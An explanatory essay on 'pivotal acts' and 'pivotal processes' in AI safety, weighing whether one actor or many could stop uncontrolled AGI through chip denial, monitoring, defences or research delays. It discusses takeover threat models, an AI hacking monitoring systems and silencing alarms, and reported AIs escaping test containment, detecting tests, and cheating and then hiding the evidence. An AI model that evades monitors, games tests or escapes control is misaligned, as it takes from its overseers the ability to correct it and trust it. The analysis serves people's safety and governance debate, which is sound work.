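# Pivotal outcomes for AI safety, and whether many actors together could reach them

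## What is a pivotal act, and how does a pivotal process differ from one?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is one action by one actor that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run outcome for humanity. The usual example is stopping every other project from building an AI that nobody can control. A pivotal outcome is the state of the world that such an act would produce, however it comes about. A pivotal process reaches that outcome through separate steps by many governments, companies and institutions. The term "pivotal act" comes from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Some of them have held that only a single forceful step could end the danger, while others think that governments, firms, inspectors and public opinion could end it piece by piece.

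### AGI, chips and training runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a slightly looser common definition, AI that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and notes that definitions vary. An early definition, from 1997 writing on international security, was based on whether machines could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations.

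Superintelligence is AI far better than people at all kinds of mental work. Researchers do not yet know how to reliably make such a system pursue what its makers intend, a problem they call alignment. If it pursued something else, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

Developers make the strongest AI models by training them. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the software reinforces whatever worked. This whole process is a training run, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every word or word fragment in the training text,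 so a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of text needs about 10^26 FLOP.

AI chips are specialised processors that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a design first used for video games. Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 as the standard for comparison, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that lower rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip almost 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. Larger runs have tended to yield more capable models, so the leading developers have bought tens and then hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers have usually packed them into large data centres with very fast connections because the chips must constantly exchange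 results.

### The guarded definition

The standard definition of a pivotal act comes from Arbital, a now-defunct website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out much of his thinking about alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page marks this as a guarded term, which readers should take care not to use more broadly than defined.

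The guard is there because of a habit of argument in which someone proposes a project, a critic shows that it matters less than hoped, and the proposer falls back on the claim that it is still relevant somehow. Arbital gives the example of an applicant for AI safety money who wants to write about robotic cars putting truck drivers out of work, mainly because such a paper is easy to finish. When a critic objects, the applicant can answer that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link may hold, but the paper would be one small influence among countless others, and its absence would change almost nothing.

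In the page's main example of a pivotal act, an AI limited to a few engineering tasks builds a device that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the copies as software, 10,000 times faster than life. Each copy could do about 27 years of work in one ordinary day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so the act would not save the world by itself. But it would change what saving the world depends on, because the copies would work much faster than everyone else and would not exist without the act.

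Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with curing cancer among the things that would not count as pivotal acts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A day later, the maintainers of the proof-checking software certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Arbital's classification holds up well, because every company that had been building more powerful AI could continue after the proof, and alignment was as open a problem as before. Williams asks whether the result is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. It may be, but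 people would still have to act on the warning before anything pivotal had happened.

Arbital also explains the idea with a card game. The deck has many ordinary cards and a few aces, which represent superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards that don't stop it. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or slowed the dealing by 1%, would be very welcome but not pivotal. Arbital gives no threshold between the one-point gain and the eighty-point gain, which leaves a lot of room for dispute about whether gains between them are pivotal.

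Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI taking over the universe also counted as a pivotal event. This made simple questions ambiguous, such as how hard a pivotal act would be. A researcher who thought destroying the world was far easier than saving it would have had two very different answers. The revised page uses "pivotal act" for good events, "existential catastrophe" for bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" for both.

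An action that delays AGI by five years is pivotal only if somebody has a plan that uses those years to achieve lasting safety, or if whoever took the action can keep up the delay until safety is achieved. Otherwise the world faces the same danger five years later.

### Why one careful group would not be enough

The demand for a pivotal act comes from an argument in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". Suppose that a careful group builds the first AGI, makes it safe, and does nothing else with it. AI chips are spread around the world and researchers keep publishing better methods, so actors with less and less computing power become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky's round figures were five more such actors within two years of the first. Making the first system safe does not make the later ones safe. He compared an AI too weak to do harm to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not prevent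 the next laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example of such a laboratory was Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta. Since one misaligned superintelligence could be enough to kill everyone, humanity's survival depends on the least careful builder.

Yudkowsky concluded that while few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest. His shorthand for the task was "burn all GPUs", which he offered as a slight overestimate of the power required and expressly not as a plan. (He also denied that any AI too weak to be dangerous could do the job, a claim with a dispute of its own.)

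The argument holds only if followers catch up quickly, at least one of them fails at alignment, and the people who already hold a safe AGI cannot shield the world from that failure by ordinary defence. Yudkowsky gave intervals for how soon followers would catch up but did not derive them, and a gap of ten years would leave far more time for other remedies than a gap of six months.

A later essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, does not rely on the second point. It assumes that many groups own an AGI and that every AGI obeys its owners, so alignment in the narrow sense has worked. The danger then comes from the owners, because the most vicious of them may order an attack first while the others hope for peace. The essay also predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI that can improve itself spreads, even if the attempt is risky.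 If that is right, technical success would not remove the problem of having many builders, and might prompt an attempt at a single pivotal act.

Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors voluntarily held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software halted completely worldwide. He saw little sign of such cooperation, since the heads of some large laboratories openly scorned AI safety. But his argument does allow for that exception, so anyone who hopes for a shared route has to show how the world could meet this condition or why a weaker one would be enough.

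### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the stretch of time in which someone could soon cause a global catastrophe by building AGI. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained why this period matters by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what that future should look like, and people who rush to lock in one version are likely to make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to work it out. But such a period can hardly begin while the next AGI project might cause a global catastrophe, because that threat forces people to make decisions under time pressure. So the acute risk period has to end before humanity tries to settle the larger questions.

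The reasoning so far doesn't depend on who acts, since a treaty could in principle produce a stable period, just as a laboratory could. MIRI's next steps introduce a single project. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require some new technology, and that AGI was the most likely way to get it in time. It concluded that a trustworthy project with a lead over its rivals should build an aligned AGI with only the capabilities the task required, though it allowed that this project might be a multinational collaboration. MIRI described this sequence as its mainline scenario and thought other paths were less likely, but likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

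MIRI, the organisation most associated with the pivotal act, has since scaled back its ambitions in alignment research and announced plans to hire more people for technical governance and communications (MIRI, 2024). It now puts much of its effort into policy and public persuasion, though this shift does not refute the 2017 chain.

Some writers use the phrase more broadly. *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate takes place, uses it for the entire time that people are able to destroy civilisation, including by nuclear war. Under this definition, the period ends only when humanity has spread so far across the stars that no one act could kill everyone. A worldwide agreement on AI chips could not end that period, but it might end the narrower one, which concerns only AGI. The argument about pivotal acts requires the narrower meaning.

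### Act, outcome and process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch separated the outcome of a pivotal act from the way it is achieved. He agreed that humanity should make a large change of course, but objected to getting the whole change from a single "agent-like entity", whether a person, an institution or an AI system, partly because of how rivals and colleagues would react to anyone planning such a thing. He defined a pivotal outcome as the changed state of the world, and a pivotal process as a route to it in which several institutions each bring about a part. For example, an "AI immune system" of secured networks and devices that shut down machines running rogue AI would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if various states and companies built it together.

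An act and a process differ here in the number of independent deciders. A government that takes a hundred steps over ten years to shut down every foreign AGI project is carrying out one long act. Two rival governments that sign a treaty in a single afternoon, and then each enforce it at home, are taking part in a process, because either could have refused. The distinction is less clear when the deciders merge. States might freely agree to set up a common agency with the power to enforce the rules against any of them, and a single actor would then be in charge. Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case of astronomical significance, but doesn't explain why it is borderline.

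Arbital's guard against strained arguments makes it hard to count a process as pivotal, because each step can, like the truck-driver paper, look useful but indirect, and small compared with everything else going on. In terms of the card deck, a process might be forty cards in a row that each improve the odds of a red ace by one percentage point. No single card is pivotal, but together they would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. The definition covers only single actions, so it doesn't settle whether the whole series is pivotal.

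The steps in a pivotal process may not add up evenly. If nine out of ten suppliers stop selling AI chips to unmonitored buyers, a determined buyer can go to the tenth, and the danger may barely fall until that supplier joins. Such a process could deliver nearly all of its benefit at the end, provided the early participants had not given up by then. Critch argued that attempting this was safer and more practical than planning for one institution to do everything, but he did not predict that humanity would succeed. Under Yudkowsky's deadline, either route must succeed before someone builds an AGI that nobody can control. Can separate actors, each free to refuse, bring about a pivotal outcome in time, or does it require a pivotal act?

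## Which states of the world would make AI development safe?

Candidate pivotal outcomes fall into five kinds. Under hardware denial, nobody outside an agreed group of countries and companies can get chips good enough to build AGI. Under chip monitoring, inspectors watch every large concentration of chips and can order it shut down. With strong defences, a rogue AI (one outside anyone's control) that tries to do catastrophic harm fails. With a research lead, careful researchers have done decades of work on alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Under lasting refusal, governments and publics keep refusing to build AGI.

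*Stages of Survival* sorts possible worlds by how capable AI has become and how many people have access to it. The essay counts an end state as safe only if it is not itself a catastrophe and is a stable equilibrium, meaning that nothing steadily pushes the world out of it. Stability is hard to achieve because access tends to spread from one group to a few and then to many, and reversing that spread is much harder. Four tests help check whether a state is stable: how many actors it covers, how long it lasts, whether cheaper training undoes it, and whether it ends the danger or only delays it. The answers in the table assume that the world has already reached the state.

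| State | Whom it covers | How long it lasts | Does cheaper training undo it? | Ends the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware denial | Outsiders only | Until outsiders make or smuggle chips | Yes, unless the limits keep tightening | Buys time |
| Chip monitoring | Every owner of a large cluster | While governments keep enforcing it | Yes, as smaller clusters become dangerous | Buys time |
| Strong defences | All builders, if every vital target is safe | While defence keeps pace with attack | Partly, by multiplying the attackers | Yes, if they hold against superintelligence |
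| Research lead | Nobody, until builders adopt the results | Indefinitely, as knowledge | No, but it leaves less time to finish | Possibly |
| Lasting refusal | Everyone who accepts it or must obey it | While people stay convinced | Partly, as fewer people can break it | Only while it lasts |

### Why the last few actors matter

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each actor a safe state doesn't cover has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that *n* such actors get through *t* years safely is then 0.99 to the power *n* × *t*. The chance of ten safe years is about 13% with twenty uncovered actors and about 82% with two. But a state that covers almost everyone can still fail if it has to last long enough, since two uncovered actors over a century are as dangerous as twenty over a decade.

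But AI developers' risks are not independent, because they use similar methods. If those methods cannot produce a safe AGI for one developer, they probably cannot for the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is very hard and a 90% chance that it is easy. If it is very hard, each uncovered actor has a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and if it is easy, nobody causes one. Each uncovered actor's overall risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of ten safe years is now 90% with twenty uncovered actors and 91% with two. Covering eighteen of the twenty therefore gains about one percentage point, compared with almost seventy under independence, and most of the benefit comes from covering the last two.

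Rivalry also links the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model of two states and finds that they are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched. An arrangement that removed eighteen weaker competitors and left two evenly matched ones might therefore make both more reckless. If each then ran a 10% yearly risk, their chance of ten safe years would be about 12%, slightly lower than for the original twenty.

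The simple formula can also understate the value of coverage. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where many actors hold AGI and the first to attack probably wins, by hiding while its AGI improves itself. Each extra holder gives the rest another reason to strike early. The number of pairs that might fight rises from one with two holders to 190 with twenty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI's governance team, gives rough estimates of how soon others would catch up if only some countries paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a pause covering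 only the leaders would mostly change who builds the dangerous system.

### Keeping chips away and keeping them in view

Hardware denial does not make the actors who keep the chips any less dangerous. If five governments hold all the advanced chips, one of them could still train a misaligned superintelligence. Denial can be pivotal only if the actors who keep the chips also accept monitoring, refuse to build AGI themselves, or know how to build it safely.

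Chip monitoring covers the members too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, a data centre where inspectors can count the chips and check how they are used. They stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total was roughly 18 million H100-equivalents, according to a forecast cited in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. Inspectors with access only to those five companies would therefore have missed more than five million, enough for over 170 simultaneous training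 runs of 10^26 FLOP if the owners pooled them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the ability to stop the chips, which it calls an "Off Switch", from the sustained use of that ability, which it calls a "Halt". People who doubt that AI is about to become dangerous could still support building an Off Switch, which makes it easier to agree on. But it protects people only if governments use it before someone builds an uncontrollable AI. Barnett and Scher favour a Halt but call it "not a complete strategy", because it only buys time, potentially decades, for research that might not succeed.

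Hardware denial and chip monitoring both become less effective as training requires less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Under the plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency could lower its limit on computation as algorithms improve. If the trend continued, though, the limit would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research that reduces the computation training needs, so their version of chip monitoring also depends on some lasting refusal to pursue that research.

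### Could people simply rebuild the chips?

An obvious objection to Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" is that people would make more, and they could do it quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of the year had been added that year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If every AI chip had vanished at the end of 2025 and production had kept to that trend, factories would have replaced the entire stock in about eight months.

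The objection loses some force if the factories are dismantled too. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They would rather leave the chips in place under inspection, so that people can keep using existing AI. Dismantling the industry would also make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain little on rivals who openly run millions, but it could gain a great deal if nobody else had any.

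Some critics argue that people who lost their chips without being persuaded of the reason would resist and rebuild, so whoever burned the chips would have to suppress humanity indefinitely. Some defenders of the example partly agree. They say the system would have to keep destroying GPUs until something better was in place, and governments would have to accept this or be unable to stop it. On either view, safety after the first day depends on lasting power over people or lasting agreement among them. The critics conclude that people and institutions matter more than chips, and they are right about what makes a safe state last. Chips still matter because inspectors can count them, which is much easier than finding out what a foreign government intends.

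A lasting refusal to build AGI answers the objection directly, since people who don't want AGI have no reason to rebuild the means of making it. Its weakness is the minority who do want AGI. In one thought experiment, an article explains alignment so clearly that no one who reads it would build a misaligned AGI by accident. The article might not stop a reader who wanted to build one on purpose. *Stages of Survival* predicts that many people will actively want to take the final steps to AGI even if the risks look very high.

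As long as frontier AI takes thousands of chips and rare skills, a majority who refuse to build it can stop the few who would. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the relevant research. If one enthusiast with a home computer could build frontier AI, refusal would have to be almost unanimous. Refusal therefore needs some form of monitoring to catch the holdouts, and monitoring in turn depends on enough people refusing that frontier AI doesn't become easy for holdouts to build.

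### Defences that make a rogue AI fail

Strong defences do not restrict who builds AGI. If they hold, another builder adds little danger, but the defences have to protect every target through which an AI could do irreparable harm. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes an "AI immune system" of devices that would shut machines down with electromagnetic pulses. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would be enough, and said that the idea needed many more details and improvements.

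In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for a superhuman AI to hack. The AI could then keep the alarm silent until it had disabled some of the devices or moved to machines they couldn't reach. If the immune system depends on watching the world's computers, it is a broader form of chip monitoring, and cheaper training would make it harder.

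Scher and colleagues accept that people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect AI capable of attacking them to arrive first. They also expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers so heavily that defence is infeasible. Defences that kept working against each stronger generation of AI would make the other four states unnecessary, but if they took ten years to build, something else would have to keep the world safe until then.

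### Decades of work before superintelligence

A lead in alignment research addresses the cause of the danger, because people who knew how to align a superintelligence could build one safely. The extreme case is Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers, who would each experience more than 800 years in a calendar month.

The example is far beyond present technology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one human brain at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because the chips' memory has to hold the state of every synapse. At the memo's lower estimate, each brain needs 3 × 10^17 operations a second at normal speed, and an H100 can do only about 6.7 × 10^13 a second on this kind of work. Fifty brains at 10,000 times normal speed would therefore need more than two billion H100s, over fifty times the 40 million H100-equivalents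 in the worldwide forecast the memo gives for the end of 2026.

The copies would also have to learn. Most demonstrations of brain emulation leave out the slower synaptic changes that form memories. A human copy without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not carry out a research project. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* puts human emulation a few decades away. The memo's author thinks it unlikely before AGI, and expects it to take at least about a year even if AGI arrived tomorrow and helped. Arbital's example is still a useful illustration of a research lead, but anyone relying on it would first need some other way to hold rivals back.

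AI systems, rather than uploads, might do the research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. Early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create.

The slower way to gain decades of research is to delay superintelligence while researchers work. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the mechanism as a verified deal between the two countries, which gives researchers a decade to work cautiously on solving alignment. The deal can end if they succeed.

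Results would still have to reach every builder, and the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting a halt reflect this. They include a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. If those conditions took too long to meet, governments might have to weigh the risk that a covert project would build superintelligence first against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

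## Could one actor bring about such a state alone?

Hardware denial is the safe state that a single actor could most plausibly impose by force, and the standard example is "burn all GPUs". Yudkowsky uses it to gauge how powerful any pivotal act would need to be. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, the transcript of a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he imagined self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but didn't name it. He thought any act powerful enough to work would be politically unacceptable, and using an example he could disown let him discuss the size of the task without defending a plan. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he told Critch that he had also wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

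Outsiders can't assess an act that its proposer keeps secret. A commenter on Critch's earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), accepted that MIRI might have good reasons to hide a workable plan, but thought outsiders should also give some weight to the possibility that MIRI was deluding itself. The GPU example is at least public, so people can check what it would involve.

### What a lasting halt would take

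Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. One of them would have to disable nearly every AI chip in the world in that time. If the forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026 is right, disabling 99.9% of them would leave 40,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. The owners of the surviving chips would first have to bring them together, and a run of that size may be too small to produce AGI. Even so, the actor would have very little room for error. It also could not practise, as an AI does when it learns Go by losing a million games, because the first failed attempt would alert everyone.

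Factories working at their 2025 pace could replace the chips in less than a year, so the actor would then have to stop them. In a fuller version of the example, the machines stay in place and block any new system that networks more than one GPU. Chip designers would study what the machines detect and try to build a chip that doesn't match it. Others would train AI on ordinary processors, which can do the same arithmetic more slowly. The actor could respond by forbidding more kinds of computer, but supply chains and much of the rest of the economy run on computers too. Defenders of the example answer that anyone with this much power could keep responding as the designers adapted. That may be true, but the actor would then have to keep intervening indefinitely instead of acting once.

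Governments would intervene, and the nearest one could arrest the team, seize the AGI and use it for something else. When a critic raised this, Yudkowsky granted that he didn't see how a project could realistically get into the required position in anything like the current world, even with alignment solved. The least implausible route he could picture was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. The critic doubted that a small state could defend itself, since it would just have destroyed a lot of other countries' property and the major powers would want the AGI for themselves. One reply was that few would threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth, but deterring every army would take a much more powerful AI than finding chips would.

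A project that survives all this must still keep the halt in force until somebody knows how to build AGI safely. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects to stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI "for a few years or decades". Even a permanent halt to rival projects might not give the winners time to think. In one thought experiment, an AI shuts down every competitor for good, but pressure within the group in charge forces a quick decision about what a more powerful successor should aim for. The group may then choose a goal with one unnoticed flaw, and humanity dies out, contentedly, over a few dozen generations.

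### Would the actor have to become a world government?

The commenter who raised the possibility of self-delusion thought these requirements meant the team would have to rule the world. After the GPUs melted, every government would see the team as an enemy, so the team would need an AI able to defeat all their armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, the team would then have to take over the governments or persuade them to go along. An AI that could do all this safely seemed hardly easier to build than a fully aligned one. Yet a pivotal act was appealing because it would need only a limited AI and a partial solution to alignment.

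Someone replied that the actor might not need military strength, because AI-driven propaganda might win governments over, or the GPU-destroying machines might do almost nothing else and be very hard to eradicate. The commenter answered that propaganda on that scale was just another way to become a world government, and that people would get around the machines' definition of a GPU.

"World government" is a slight overstatement, because an actor that enforced one rule about chips would not have to collect taxes or run schools. But no state could refuse that rule, and an actor able to enforce it against the United States and China could enforce almost anything else. The objection therefore shows how much power a successful actor would hold and why everyone else would resist, but not that success is impossible.

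A project might gain such power through an ordinary design decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI would by default evolve into a de facto world government, assuming alignment is achievable. The project has to choose a constitution for its AGI to follow, and the most obvious choice gives the project's governing board final authority wherever the constitution is unclear and over any changes to it. The board would then have ultimate control over how the AGI behaves. If Forethought is right, a single actor that had solved alignment and was far enough ahead could become able to impose a pivotal outcome without having sought that power.

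### The dilemma of weak pivotal acts

A cautious project would prefer to use an AI too weak to hurt anyone. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky denies that a weak pivotal act exists, and Critch, who rejects the idea of one institution acting alone, agrees with him on this point. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is safe only because it is weak can do nothing that capable people could not already do for themselves.
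2. People cannot at present stop every other AGI project, because the people behind those projects are about as capable and don't want to stop.
3. So an AI that is safe only because it is weak cannot stop every other project.
4. An AI strong enough to stop them would also be strong enough to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned.
5. So anyone who wants to use AI for a pivotal act must first align a dangerous AI.

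The conclusion doesn't depend on a strict standard of safety. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods can't achieve even this.

The claim that a weak AI adds nothing is too strong, because some tasks are beyond people for lack of money and time, not intelligence. An AI no cleverer than a competent customs officer might matter a great deal if a government ran a million copies to read every shipping record in the world. No government could afford to pay people to do that. But the copies would need access to the records, which only governments can grant. Weak AI could make inspection much cheaper for states that have agreed to it, which helps a pivotal process more than it helps a lone actor. A shortage of resources and time would also slow a superintelligence, since it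 would have to build its machines before using them.

A company cannot stop other AI projects, but a major government already has the means to close a large share of the world's advanced chip factories by force. It lacks a reason that its own public and its allies would accept, and a way to keep the factories closed without starting a war or driving the work underground. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that no pivotal act seemed to be within human power, because otherwise people could go and do it now. But that inference confuses being unwilling to act with being unable to. An AI too weak to outwit anyone might still help to change minds, although Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of using GPT-4 to improve public debate because it would not stop the next laboratory.

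Some critics dispute the claim that any sufficiently strong AI is dangerous. They say it assumes a jump from weak systems that can't help to strong systems that kill by default, with nothing useful in between. If abilities grow smoothly, a moderately strong AI might be able to perform a pivotal act. A defender of the argument replied that smooth growth isn't enough. The act must also require less ability than causing a catastrophe does, and smooth growth doesn't guarantee that. The defender added that the best way to win the argument would be to name an act that meets this condition. Nobody has yet named one that both sides accept, which counts against the critics but doesn't prove that no such act exists.

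### Could an AI be narrow but strong?

The dilemma assumes that ability is a single scale. An AI that was far better than people in one field and helpless in the others might escape it. Ngo proposed to Yudkowsky that AI systems which mainly learn to predict or answer questions could understand the world better than people while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

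Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. For example, if aliens had promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, a project could try to train a shallow system to find the proof through enormous memory and search. But no such offer exists, and a proof would not otherwise stop AGI projects. When Ngo suggested that AI could instead speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having AI engineer tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo called this a crux, a point on which their wider disagreement depended.

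Yudkowsky also doubted that a narrow AI would stay narrow. He argued that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. Its makers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He thought that designing machines to solve a hard engineering problem would similarly draw on ways of thinking that work just as well against people. Ngo answered that evolution shaped human minds for survival and rivalry, and hardly at all for science. He argued that an AI trained on science could therefore get very good at it before it got good at taking power, though neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

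The politics of the GPU example make it even harder to rely on a narrow AI. An AI confined to engineering might find and disable chips, but it could not negotiate with governments, anticipate their countermeasures or keep a frightened public calm. People could do those things, but then the project would need allies and would no longer be acting alone. Otherwise the AI would have to understand people very well, which is the ability Yudkowsky most wanted a limited AI to lack. Another commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch the world's AGI projects and intervene locally without destroying property on a large scale. The copies would have the human judgement that the narrow AI lacks, but brain emulation is well out of reach for now because it needs so much computing power.

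Five years after the conversation, there is some evidence on Ngo's question. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. This shows that an AI can help solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics without disaster following, which supports Ngo's view, at least up to this level of ability. But Yudkowsky's view is supported on another point, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and converses about almost anything, not a system that can do only mathematics.

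The behavior of recent models is less reassuring. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky writes that AIs have broken out of containment during testing. The latest ones usually detect when someone is testing them, and may write code that cheats on a test and then removes the evidence. These models are not yet deadly, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so their behavior doesn't show that a system strong enough for a pivotal act would turn against its makers, but it does make it harder to check beforehand that such a system wouldn't. The gain in ability since 2021 has therefore weakened the idea that great intellectual feats must come with catastrophe, but the dilemma's conclusion about pivotal acts largely stands.

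### Is one actor still more likely to succeed than many?

These obstacles might matter little if the alternative is even harder. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this case against Critch in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He accepted that aiming to act alone causes problems, but said Critch had only listed them. He thought the useful comparison was between aiming for an act by one actor and aiming for a joint act by all the major governments, and that the first was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other players would react.

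Wentworth's evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had heard plenty of ideas for regulating it and seen frightening demonstrations, yet the world had not banned it. He thought AI would be harder to ban because its worst problems are difficult to notice and it is enormously profitable. Yudkowsky made the same comparison and invited Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he considered a far simpler task.

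Another commenter pointed out that dangerous viruses threaten people much more than they threaten states, while an AI that could convincingly overthrow a government threatens the state itself. States tend to protect their own survival, so governments might respond to such a demonstration with a ban on AI even though they had tolerated the virus research. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster, since the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping AI development. He noted that there was still no ban and didn't expect one.

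Wentworth's "multiple orders of magnitude" means that one actor is at least a hundred times as likely to succeed as many acting together. Since no chance can exceed 100%, this can be true only if joint action has a chance of 1% or less. Anyone who gives the major governments even a 2% chance of agreeing on an effective halt has to reject the comparison as stated, though they could still think that one actor has better odds.

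The chance of carrying out an act also differs from the chance that it ends well. For example, if a project had a 20% chance of building an AI able to stop its rivals, but only one in ten such AIs were aligned, it would have a 2% chance of success and an 18% chance of causing the catastrophe it meant to prevent. A joint halt can begin without an aligned AGI, and a failed negotiation loses time but doesn't directly put a dangerous AI in charge. Critch replied that Wentworth kept analysing the act without the intentions leading up to it, and that those intentions would alarm other laboratories long before anyone was ready to act.

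### A political problem treated as a technical one

"Do not build AGI" is a rule about what people may do. A majority can adopt it and enforce it against those who disagree, or a minority with overwhelming power can force it on everyone. Some critics say "pivotal act" is merely a technical name for the second option. On this view, a better machine for disabling chips would not solve the problem, because the hard part is getting people to accept the rule. Otto Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, likewise calls the core of the traditional act "social, not technical", and suppressive.

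As the criticism says, technology cannot supply consent, but it does affect how much consent a rule needs. Defenders of pivotal acts can point out that the political route involves force too. If people could train dangerous AI across ordinary home computers, a democratic majority would need very intrusive powers to prevent it. The two options differ in who authorises the force and whether the people subject to it can change the rule later. When a project acts alone, they can do so only if the project chooses to let them.

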